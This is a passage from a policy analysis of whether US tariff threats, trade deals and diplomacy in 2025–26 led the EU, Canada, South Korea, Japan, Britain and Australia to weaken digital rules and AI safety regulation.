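On 24 November, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met EU ministers in Brussels. Corlin (2025), in *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*, reports that Lutnick linked lower duties on steel and aluminium to softer enforcement of digital rules. The US tariff on both metals was 50 percent, according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, told Bloomberg that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation".

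An offer to lower a tariff raises different questions from a threat to impose one. The steel tariff was already in place, so the EU had to judge whether Washington would really lower it and whether the saving was worth softening its rules. Its refusal suggests that it either valued those rules highly or didn't trust the relief to last. The August threat, which came just after a signed deal, gave it some reason for distrust.

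On 16 December the USTR condemned lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives as discriminatory, in a post quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations. It warned that American law permits fees and restrictions on foreign services, and said it would take a similar approach to other countries "that pursue an EU-style strategy". It also listed European service companies that had enjoyed access to the American market. According to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, they included the logistics group DHL, the software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral AI. The same article cites an anonymous source who said that a Section 301 case was being prepared.

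Mistral's place on the list made an AI company a target for retaliation, although the complaints behind the dispute were not about AI. The listing could affect AI policy indirectly. Fees or restrictions on Mistral's American business would give the company, one of Europe's few developers of advanced models, a reason to want the dispute to end, whatever it thought of the laws that caused it.

After December the EU made some procedural concessions. ITIF quotes Greer as saying in April 2026 that the United States was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever". Five months earlier Ribera had ruled out negotiation. Discussing how to enforce the law does not amend it, but the United States had wanted such talks for years, and getting them is the clearest result of its pressure on digital rules in this period.

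The trade deal moved slowly through the EU's institutions, and the European Parliament approved the legislation on 16 June 2026, by 440 votes to 151 with 50 abstentions. Stan (2026), in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, observes that it left the conflict over the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act unresolved. Member states gave their final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). Parliament had insisted on safeguards, so the legislation includes a suspension clause, which allows the EU to withdraw its tariff cuts, and a sunset clause, under which the cuts expire unless the EU renews them. Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*, presents these clauses as Parliament's answer to a possible breach of American commitments.

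In mid-June, just before a G7 summit, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine and champagne unless France repealed its 3 percent digital services tax. On 26 June he extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. Binkley (2026) notes in *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* that digital taxes were not part of the EU deal and that it was unclear how Trump would carry out the threat.

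The United States could use Section 301 most quickly against digital taxes. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration investigated actual or planned taxes in 11 jurisdictions and found that some of them discriminated against American firms. It suspended the resulting tariffs to allow negotiations on an international tax framework, but the United States withdrew from that framework in 2025. The current administration has said it may renew the old investigations, but by the end of October 2026 it had neither done so nor started new ones.

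The most specific threat came in July. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported on 21 July that 25 members of Congress had asked Trump to open trade investigations. Their letter was about the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 23 July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own shopping, hotel and travel services in search results and for restricting app developers from telling users about cheaper offers outside its app store. Google had 60 days to comply or face further fines.

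Greer replied that the EU's total fines on Google exceeded 2 percent of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute. He also said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (*Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says*, Euronews, 2026). On 24 July Trump announced that he would "immediately initiate a 301 Investigation" and that the EU's penalties would be reversed. He falsely claimed that the EU had fined the companies without explanation; the Commission had published its reasons the day before. More than three months later, the Congressional Research Service listed six Section 301 investigations under the second Trump administration, including one into German drug prices but none into European digital law.

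In October, according to a POLITICO report quoted in Penfrat (2026), the administration again warned that it would not lower tariffs on steel and a range of other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. The Commission relayed the warning to EU governments and declined to comment. By late November the Commission was pressing Washington to respect the 15 percent ceiling, and on 1 December Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026) reported that the deal was in difficulty.

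This record gives European governments reason to think the next threat is less likely to be carried out. It does not show that the threats were empty, because a government can also make a threat to start talks or to discourage the next fine, and that kind of success is hard to see. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, which for Google would mean tens of billions of euros. The public record does not show whether the Commission kept the July fine to €890 million because that was proportionate to the offence, or partly because it feared a bigger dispute.

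The tariffs that the US did impose may have reduced its leverage. Trump threatened the EU over Google a few hours after the forced labour tariffs took effect. By then, the EU had ratified its side of the trade deal and was facing new tariffs anyway, for reasons unrelated to digital law, so it had less reason to concede.

### Discrimination or the right to regulate

ITIF makes the fullest American case against European digital rules, focusing on the Digital Markets Act. The law applies to "gatekeepers", companies that run a major platform service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A gatekeeper must also have either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. Five of the seven gatekeepers are American: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The others are ByteDance, which is Chinese,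 and Booking.com, which is European.

ITIF considers a law that falls so heavily on American firms discriminatory, whatever its wording. It also objects that the Digital Markets Act bans certain conduct outright and gives companies no chance to argue that the conduct benefits competition. Ordinary competition law requires regulators to show that a company is dominant and that its conduct causes harm. ITIF prefers a negotiated solution and recommends Section 301 as a last resort, but after Trump's July announcement ITIF (2026) welcomed the investigation as a warning to the EU.

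The charge of discrimination is weaker than the criticism of the law's design. Most gatekeepers are American because most of the largest platforms are American, and Booking.com has the same duties as Apple. Legislators can choose a size threshold to catch foreign firms and spare local ones, but hardly any European platforms are large enough to need sparing. The criticism of the law's outright bans would be just as strong if every gatekeeper were European, so it is a better argument about competition policy than about trade.

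ITIF also worries about other countries copying the EU's law. It points to Britain's 2024 law on digital markets, Japan's law on smartphone software, and proposals in South Korea and Australia, though it accepts that these differ from the EU's law. Britain, for example, writes separate rules for each company and lets companies justify their conduct. The USTR's warning in December about countries with an "EU-style strategy" reflects the same concern. CEPA expects other governments to hesitate before following the EU. If so, American pressure on Brussels may have its largest effects outside the EU, by deterring governments from bringing similar bills to a vote.

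The Commission usually replies that its rules apply equally to every company operating in the EU. European officials also object to the United States deciding what those rules should be. Berg argues that rolling back technology laws on request would let the United States set the limits of acceptable regulation in Europe. In the Centre for European Reform's *Trump's tech bros pose 'existential threat' to EU, says Brussels* (2025), Berg calls the American position a demand for "regulatory subordination" because it makes access to the American market depend on how Europe regulates itself.

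Berg acknowledges that refusing would be expensive. He estimates that a 20 percent tariff on all EU goods would reduce exports to the United States by about $200 billion a year, a third of the total. Higher exports of services would bring the net loss down to $166 billion. Berg still advises against giving in, partly because European governments could not afford to give up value-added tax, which Trump also attacks. Berg also warns that if the EU makes concessions in the steel and aluminium talks alone, it may have to return to the table and concede more over Trump's other tariffs. In the bargaining model, this concern falls under *R*, the cost of inviting further demands.

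Later events are fairly consistent with that warning, since the demands continued after both the joint statement and the cuts to the supply chain laws. This is limited evidence, however, because the administration had announced most of its complaints before the EU conceded anything and might have pursued them anyway. Berg also leaves room for compromise over how the EU implements its recent laws. The talks on enforcing the Digital Markets Act fit that approach, since they allow the Commission to adjust how it enforces the law while insisting that the law itself is unchanged.

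Open US pressure may protect the rules it is meant to weaken. CEPA reports that Commission and member state officials privately think the American attacks are more likely to hinder than help their own efforts to cut regulation, because European leaders don't want to be seen giving in to a foreign government. These officials have an interest in asking Washington to be quiet, so their view is not conclusive. But the argument is plausible, and it applies to the AI Act as much as to the platform laws.

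### Whether the AI Act was ever a specific demand

The AI Act was part of the broader US complaint about EU rules. In February 2025, Berg included it in a long list of EU laws the United States objected to, along with food safety standards, data protection and the platform laws. CEPA describes how the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and national digital taxes are bundled in debate in Washington. A US official who demanded softer digital rules may well have had the AI Act in mind among them.

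Nothing in the trade dispute was conditional on this change to Europe's AI rules, though. The joint statement doesn't mention it, the lawmakers' letter was about the two platform laws, and ITIF based its proposed Section 301 case on the Digital Markets Act. The trade threats therefore fail the first check for American influence, which is whether Washington asked for the particular change. American diplomats and companies may have made more precise requests outside the trade dispute, but those would be evidence for a different channel.

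The most informative case is the meeting of 24 November 2025, where Lutnick and Greer put their terms to the EU's trade commissioner and to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy. Virkkunen had proposed simplifying the AI Act the week before. According to Eunews (2025), her package already "winks at US multinationals". But at the meeting the Americans complained about the Digital Markets Act and similar laws, with their thresholds and aggressive enforcement. If the Commission meant its AI proposal partly as a gesture to Washington, it got no relief on steel in return. Because the proposal came first, the steel offer can't have caused it, although the threats made earlier in the year might have contributed.

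Timing probably explains much of the American focus on platforms. The Commission issued its first fines under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Trump made several of his threats in direct response to fines. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose AI models until 2 August 2026, so American companies had no AI penalty to complain about before then.

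That protection has now gone. The discrimination argument would also apply to the AI safety rules, though less well. By the count Nagrath cites, American companies make up 58 percent of the developers probably above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, compared with 71 percent of the gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. If the Commission fines an American developer under the safety rules, which are meant to prevent severe harm from AI, the administration will have the same kind of grievance that led Trump to promise an investigation over Google.

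## Digital commitments in trade deals with Canada, South Korea, Japan and Britain

The threats against the EU lost some of their force as the months passed and Washington opened no investigation. A written commitment is more durable, because once an ally has agreed not to tax or regulate American technology companies in a certain way, the United States can oppose a new law simply by accusing the ally of violating the agreement. The Trump administration sought such commitments from several allies, and Canada and South Korea made the largest digital concessions.

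### How a promise outlasts a threat

A threat can turn into a lasting constraint in four stages:

1. **Demand.** Washington objects to a rule, often after American companies have complained about it, and threatens a penalty.
2. **Clause.** The ally promises in writing to drop the rule, or to avoid rules of that type.
3. **Monitoring.** American companies and officials look out for new laws that might conflict with the promise. The USTR also publishes a list of foreign trade barriers every year.
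4. **Penalty for delay.** If the ally is slow to act or passes a conflicting law, Washington raises a tariff or withholds something it had offered.

A repealed tax can be brought back after the next election. Geist (2026) points out in *Digital Trade Alignment* that a repeal is difficult for any later government to undo once it becomes a trade commitment. Washington also doesn't have to win the same argument again with each new government. In *The Rules Washington Is Writing*, Appleton counts nine of the administration's new "agreements on reciprocal trade" that prohibit digital services taxes.

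How much a deal constrains an ally depends on its wording. It is easy to check whether a country has a digital services tax, but much harder to check whether it has kept a promise to avoid "unnecessary" barriers. If the deal has no procedure for settling disputes, the United States can decide for itself whether the ally has kept that promise.

### Canada's digital tax and the talks that followed

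Canada enacted a 3 percent digital services tax in 2024, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Just before that date, Trump announced that he was "terminating ALL discussions on Trade with Canada" because of the tax, as The Nightly's *Canada rescinds Digital Services Tax after Trump cuts off US trade talks* reports. On 29 June, the Canadian finance minister halted collection and promised to repeal the tax. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) attributes the decision to "anticipation of a mutually beneficial comprehensive trade arrangement". In return, Trump agreed with Canada's prime minister to resume talks and aim for a deal by 21 July.

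American influence is easier to establish here than anywhere else in this period. Washington objected to the tax by name, and Canada gave way within days, citing the trade talks as its reason. Canada also had far more at stake in trade than in the tax. Its parliamentary budget office had expected the tax to raise about C$7.2 billion over five years, whereas Canadian exports to the United States are worth roughly US$400 billion a year. The government may not have valued the tax very highly, since it had always said it would prefer an international agreement.

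The July deadline passed without a comprehensive deal, but Canada still completed its concession by repealing its digital tax. Parliament approved the repeal on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) backdates the repeal to 20 June 2024, so in law the tax never applied.

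The United States next got its way on streaming. Canada's Online Streaming Act lets the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, make large streaming services pay towards Canadian content. In May 2026 the CRTC tripled the required payments, and in early June the government ordered it to review that decision. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada orders CRTC review of Online Streaming Act decision* (2026) mentions pressure from broadcasting associations' protests and from the approaching review of the trade pact between Canada, the United States and Mexico. By July the government had abandoned the payment system entirely.

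Heiber (2026), a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce, gave the USTR some of the credit for this concession. The Government of Canada's *Implementing the Online Streaming Act* lists the cost to subscribers first and also cites trade obligations. Both accounts are self-interested, because a lobbyist wants to show that lobbying works and a minister wants to look independent. Higher subscription prices would have been unpopular anyway, so the concession is weaker evidence of American influence than the tax.

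On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to renew the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) in its current form. The pact now faces annual reviews until 2036, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*. These reviews give Washington a regular occasion to raise its complaints. Later that month Trump announced 50 percent tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, or 5 percent of Canada's exports to the United States. Gillies, Wiseman and Kim (2026), in *Trump says US and Canada have a trade deal*, report that his stated grievances were about cars, alcohol and cheese.

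Digital rules came back as part of the settlement. On 18 August the USTR announced in a post that a deal would include "digital trade alignment" (quoted in Appleton, 2026, *Reading the Trade War*). Canada had published nothing comparable, so Canadians first learned of the term from the US. Geist expected "alignment" to mean formal commitments on the digital tax and the streaming payments, probably the end of a law that makes platforms pay for news links, and tighter limits on requirements to keep data in Canada, none of which is an AI safety rule.

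The talks collapsed on 21 August and the tariffs took effect. Geist (2026), in *Culture Off the Table?*, finds that Canada was willing to give up payments it had imposed on American companies, but not its power to regulate how streaming services promote Canadian and French-language work, which its ambassador called non-negotiable. Quebec had also passed its own law on French-language content, which the federal government could not have traded away.

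Canada retaliated in September, but the two countries later resumed talks. In mid-November Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Washington had backed away from its demands on culture and the French language, according to ABC News' *Canada’s Carney reports progress in trade talks with Trump* (2026). About a week later the US trade representative said that a deal was close, according to Global News' *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says*. If Carney's account is right, Canada kept its position on cultural regulation despite a 50 percent tariff, although it had given up its digital tax within days of a US threat to end trade talks. This difference fits the bargaining model, since Canadian governments value control over culture far more than the modest revenue from the tax.

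### Why Canada has no general AI law

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, would have placed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. Amendments proposed in 2023 would have added duties for general-purpose systems, so the act could have become a basis for AI safety rules. The Wire Report (2025) describes strong opposition from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American industry group whose members include Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta. The CCIA asked the USTR for a "firm response".

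The bill died in January 2025, as Baker McKenzie notes in its account of Canadian AI policy. It died because Parliament was suspended on 6 January, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. Trump took office two weeks later, so his revocation of Biden's AI order cannot explain the bill's failure. In November 2024 he had threatened Canada with a 25 percent tariff over migration and drugs, not AI, and disagreement over how to respond added to the pressure on Trudeau. American policy could still help explain why the next government did not revive the bill.

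The Canadian government published its plans in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in June 2026. The law firm Miller Thomson concludes that Canada does not, for now, intend to pass a comprehensive AI law, and that its approach is closer to the American one than to the EU's. The strategy points to a domestic motive. Only 12 percent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants to reach 60 percent by 2034. That target gives it a reason to avoid broad new duties, whatever Washington thinks. The strategy also treats dependence on foreign technology as a weakness to overcome, which suggests that it was not meant to win favor with the Trump administration.

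Canada is still pursuing AI regulation. The strategy sets aside C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study emerging risks and evaluate models. On 10 June the government introduced a bill that would require AI chatbot services to reduce the risk of communicating harmful content and to have emergency measures for users in crisis, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The government proposed these legal duties on developers, many of them American, during a trade dispute. The duties would protect individual users, especially children, but would not require anyone to test whether a frontier model could help build a weapon. In November Canada joined an international AI safety declaration, which Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* presents as lacking means of enforcement.

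### An older clause on source code

The trade commitment that bears most directly on AI safety predates all these disputes. Article 19.16 of the North American pact, in force since July 2020, bars each country from requiring access to a program's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software. The US-Japan digital trade agreement, in force since January 2020, has a similar provision. Both agreements allow regulators and courts to require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal case.

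If Canada barred companies from releasing a frontier model without first giving the government its code, an American developer would have a good argument that the law broke the pact. A law requiring the developer to run safety tests and report the results would be much easier to defend, because it would not demand code. Laws that give officials access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, fall somewhere in between, because the drafters were not thinking of weights and it is unclear whether "source code" includes them. The clause therefore limits how an ally can inspect frontier models but does not prevent it from requiring tests.

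### South Korea's promise on platforms

South Korea has gone through all four stages. In November 2025 the United States and South Korea set out their trade deal in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025). The United States agreed to a 15 percent tariff on most Korean goods, and South Korea promised $350 billion of investment. Both also committed to ensuring that American companies do not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers in terms of laws and policies concerning digital services". The clause names network usage fees and online platform regulations as examples.

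AI rules are not among the examples, and the fact sheet mentions AI only as a field for investment and military cooperation. But the examples are introduced by the word "including", so the list is open. A chatbot that Koreans use over the internet is plausibly a digital service, so the United States could argue that an AI rule is an unnecessary barrier. The fact sheet does not define "unnecessary" or provide a way to settle disagreements over it.

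The promise seemed to affect Korean legislation almost at once. President Lee Jae-myung had campaigned on an Online Platform Act to restrain large platforms, but the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that his party was expected to put the bill on hold. CCIA (2025) welcomed the commitments and looked forward to their use against "burdensome bills" on platforms. The clause delayed the legislation but did not remove the political demand for it, and a year later a bill on fair dealing by online platforms was again pending. In early November 2026, American business groups asked the USTR to oppose that bill, a telecoms bill and limits on delivery platforms' fees, according to *美 추가 관세 발표 임박⋯韓 '15% 상한' 지켜질까* (정, 2026).

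Monitoring has extended beyond platform bills to a penalty on a single company. According to the newspaper Edaily (2026), the White House argued in November 2026 that a Korean fine on Coupang broke the promise of fair treatment. The two governments had illustrated that clause with network fees and platform regulations. Coupang is an online retailer with American headquarters that makes most of its sales in Korea. An earlier Section 301 file on the company already included the White House fact sheet as an exhibit.

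In July 2026 Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, told Google, Apple and other American companies in Washington that Korea's digital laws do not target any country (iNews24, 2026). The best quantitative evidence of discrimination against American firms is in *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026), which found that the average competition fine on an American firm between 2016 and 2025 was 21 times the average for a Korean firm. Fines for abuse of a dominant position made up 87 percent of the American penalties, and without them the ratio fell to three.

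That drop shows how much the headline figure depends on the kind of case. Dominance cases tend to involve very large companies and large fines, so a handful can change the average a lot. A ratio of three is more interesting, but it could still reflect the size of the American firms that operate in Korea. A fairer test would compare fines on American and Korean companies of similar size for similar offences.

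Washington has already threatened to punish delay once, when Trump announced a tariff increase in January 2026. In November the USTR proposed a new tariff over excess manufacturing capacity. It could add up to 2.5 percentage points to an existing 12.5 percent tariff over forced labour, which keeps the total within the agreed 15 percent (The Korea Times, *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling*, 2026). *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee, 2026) reports that the rate could rise to 25 percent if consultations fail or South Korea does not meet its commitments.

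The proposal left out the Coupang dispute and platform rules (Newspim, 2026), but the USTR was considering a separate Section 301 investigation of Korean digital regulation. Eighteen Republican members of Congress had told the USTR that the rules could cost the American economy up to $525 billion over ten years. South Korea got a tariff ceiling in exchange for its promises, but it may have to defend that ceiling each time it regulates a technology company.

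### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Unlike most American allies, South Korea has a general AI law that includes some safety rules. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, two months after the fact sheet. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI and must manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations must also identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system for responding to safety incidents. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

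The maximum fine under the Korean law is low, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until January 2027 at the earliest. Domestic causes seem sufficient to explain this grace period. Korean start-ups had complained that they were not ready to comply, and President Lee wanted the country to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. The grace period came after the trade deal with Washington, but the Korean science ministry announced it before the two governments published their fact sheet. The trade talks may still have made ministers more willing to listen.

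It is more telling that the safety duties took effect at all, which suggests that the digital clause was not meant to remove them. Washington had an obvious opportunity to object in January, when it was already threatening South Korea over the trade deal, but the reason it gave for the threat was the delay in approving the deal. The end of the grace period will be a better test, because the White House has treated a fine on Coupang as a breach of the promise and could treat a fine on an American AI developer the same way. The act's requirement to appoint a local representative would help its case, because it applies only to foreign companies above a certain size.

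### Japan's light law

The United States had little to object to in Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025. The act is mainly a framework for encouraging AI research and use. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, and companies have a duty to cooperate, but the act contains no fines. Ministers had settled on this approach by February 2025, when they sent the bill to parliament, before Trump announced tariffs on most of the world in April. They worried that Japanese businesses and citizens were slow to adopt AI, and believed existing laws could deal with most harms.

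Japan agreed its trade deal with the United States in July 2025, after it had passed its AI law. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for a 15 percent tariff. The terms covered cars, rice and other goods, and did not require Japan to change its AI rules.

In October the United States and Japan signed a separate technology memorandum in Tokyo. It calls for "pro-innovation" AI policy and for exports of American and Japanese AI technology, and it supports cooperation between the two countries' government institutes for testing AI. The memorandum is not legally binding. If a future Japanese government wanted to make testing of frontier models compulsory, it could argue that this was compatible with innovation, but American officials could cite the memorandum in objecting.

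Japan has been firmer on competition. Its law on smartphone software, which makes Apple and Google open their systems to rival app stores and payment services, took full effect in December 2025. Japan's friendly AI policy has not spared it from trade pressure, as it was also covered by the American investigation into excess industrial capacity, which was due to report in late November 2026. The Japanese case is mostly evidence against American influence, because it shows that an ally can adopt light AI rules without an American demand. Similar choices elsewhere therefore may not be concessions.

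### Britain's tax and its suspended technology deal

Britain charges a 2 percent digital services tax on large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. The tax raises about £800 million a year, most of it from American companies. Trump named it in his memorandum of February 2025, and British ministers discussed changing it. But when the two countries reached their first trade agreement in May 2025, Britain kept the tax and agreed only to negotiate further on digital trade. In November the Treasury reviewed the tax and decided to keep it.

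Britain and the United States signed their Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. Like the later memorandum with Japan, it is not legally binding and promotes "pro-innovation" AI policy. It also covers quantum computing and nuclear energy, and provides for Britain's AI Security Institute to work with its American counterpart on understanding the most advanced models. The deal does not require Britain to change any AI law, and Britain did not yet have a general one because ministers had not introduced the AI bill they had promised.

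The deal would take effect only alongside substantial progress on the trade agreement from May, which let American officials hold it back over an unrelated dispute. They suspended it in December 2025, and press reports attributed the decision to frustration with slow progress on British trade barriers, including the digital services tax, other digital regulation and food standards.

In South Korea, Washington used tariffs to obtain promises about digital rules. In Britain it used an unusual form of issue linkage, withholding cooperation on technology, including AI safety, to obtain concessions on taxes and food. The harm to Britain is harder to estimate than that of a tariff, because much of the promised investment came from private companies that had their own reasons to build data centres there. An ally that values joint work on frontier models might still make concessions to keep it, probably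 by cutting a tax, since it has no AI safety rule to offer.

Pressure on other British digital rules continued in 2026. In June, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on any country with a digital services tax, which would include Britain. The United States has also opposed age verification in Britain, according to Geist. Age checks concern children's access to online services and have little to do with severe risks from AI.

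### Australia's decision not to legislate

Australia, unlike Britain, had a detailed plan for binding AI rules. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, risk management and human oversight, for AI in high-risk settings and for highly capable general-purpose models. In December 2025 it published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws instead of the guardrails and promised about A$30 million for an AI Safety Institute.

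Australia's decision to drop its proposed AI guardrails seems to have had more to do with domestic pressures than with Trump's deregulation and tariffs, although the dates are consistent with US influence. After the election of May 2025, the minister who had championed the guardrails lost his post. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing them until a review had shown that existing laws were inadequate. Australian business groups were also worried about the cost. Competition with a less regulated United States may have strengthened their argument, but no trade clause obliged Australia to drop the plan.

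Australia's other decisions in the same weeks make it even less likely that its decision on the guardrails was a concession to Washington. In November 2025 its parliament required large streaming services to spend money on Australian programmes, and in December a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect. Both measures fell heavily on American companies, which, along with American officials, complained about them much more than about the guardrails. A government that wanted to placate Washington would have started with those measures. 정 cites a later Politico report that the USTR was considering a Section 301 investigation of digital rules in Australia, South Korea and the EU.

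### The five cases compared

The table gives each country's results on the four checks for American influence. "Changed" in the fourth column means the government repealed, weakened or dropped an existing or proposed duty concerning severe risks from the most capable models.

| Country | Main US demand | What the ally did | AI safety rule changed? | Likely domestic causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Repeal the digital services tax; end streaming payments; "digital trade alignment" | Repealed the tax and abandoned the payments; refused to give up cultural regulation | No rule in force. The AI bill died before Trump took office, and the next government did not revive it | Suspension of Parliament; low business use of AI; fear of higher streaming prices |
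| South Korea | No discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in digital services | Made the promise; platform legislation stalled, but a bill was pending again by late 2026 | No. Safety duties took effect in January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | Start-ups unready to comply; ambition to lead in AI |
| Japan | Investment and access for American goods; no demand to change its AI law in the trade deal | Promised $550 billion of investment; signed a technology memorandum | No. It had chosen a law without fines before the deal | Slow adoption of AI; confidence in existing laws |
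| Britain | Cut the digital services tax and other trade barriers | Kept the tax through 2025; Washington suspended the technology deal | No rule in force to change | Revenue from the tax; delay to the AI bill |
| Australia | Complaints about streaming, news and social media rules | Went ahead with streaming and social media rules | Yes. It dropped proposed guardrails that covered highly capable models | Change of minister; Productivity Commission's advice; business worries about cost |

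## Speeches, lobbying and visa bans

Diplomacy usually leaves less evidence than a trade deal, whose text anyone can compare with what an ally did afterwards. But the Trump administration began its campaign against foreign AI regulation in public. On 11 February 2025, ten days before the memorandum that threatened tariffs, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international meetings that Britain started in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit.

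### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the four priorities he set out:

- keep American AI technology the gold standard worldwide;
- avoid excessive regulation of AI;
- remove ideological bias from AI;
- make sure that growth from AI benefits workers.

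The first was partly a sales pitch. Vance said that the United States had everything needed for AI, from chip design to finished applications, according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful free model. DW quotes him as saying that buying it "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

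Under his second priority, he called for international rules that would help companies create AI "rather than strangle it", as TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports, and asked Europeans to approach AI with more optimism. He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology firms, according to Newsday. He criticised the Digital Services Act and the EU's data protection law by name. He did not name the AI Act, and he set no deadline or penalty. European officials could tell that Washington disliked their approach, but not which legal provisions they would have to change to satisfy it.

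Vance also suggested that large AI companies ask for safety regulation to protect themselves from smaller competitors. This is a reasonable worry about rules that apply to firms of every size, since start-ups have fewer lawyers to handle compliance. It is a weaker objection to the EU's AI safety rules, which cover only the few developers whose models pose systemic risk.

### Britain's refusal to sign the declaration

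According to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, the summit's closing declaration committed signatories to widen digital access, avoid market concentration and cooperate on regulation. Sixty national governments, including China's, signed it, as did the EU and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused, "apparently for contrary reasons" in the words of the Law Gazette.

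The United States gave no reasons for not signing the declaration, while Britain said that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. Downing Street also said that it did not reflect Britain's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The prime minister's spokesman said that the decision was "not about the U.S." Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and noted that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

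If those were the real reasons, Britain refused to sign because the declaration did too little about dangerous AI, while Vance thought governments worried too much about the danger. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). A vague declaration does little harm, so wanting a stronger one is an odd reason to reject it. Wanting to avoid siding with the EU and China against a new American president would explain the refusal at least as well.

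Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name fits both explanations, because it matched the government's stated interest in national security and dropped the word "safety", which Vance had just disparaged. But the institute went on testing frontier models, and Britain's refusal to sign the declaration changed no developer's legal duties. Two other decisions at about the same time concerned legislation.

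### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. Someone who sues over a hiring program, for example, usually cannot see how the program reached its decision. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

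On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the directive for withdrawal, and it presented the programme to the European Parliament the next day. Its stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. By early August it had confirmed the withdrawal of the directive and an unrelated proposal on patents (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)).

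The case that American pressure led the Commission to drop the directive does badly on the four checks, even though the dates coincide. Vance did not ask in his speech for the directive to be dropped. The Commission adopted its work programme on the day of the speech and normally prepares it over weeks, so the speech is unlikely to have changed it. Trump's return to office could have influenced the decision earlier, but only as part of the general political climate.

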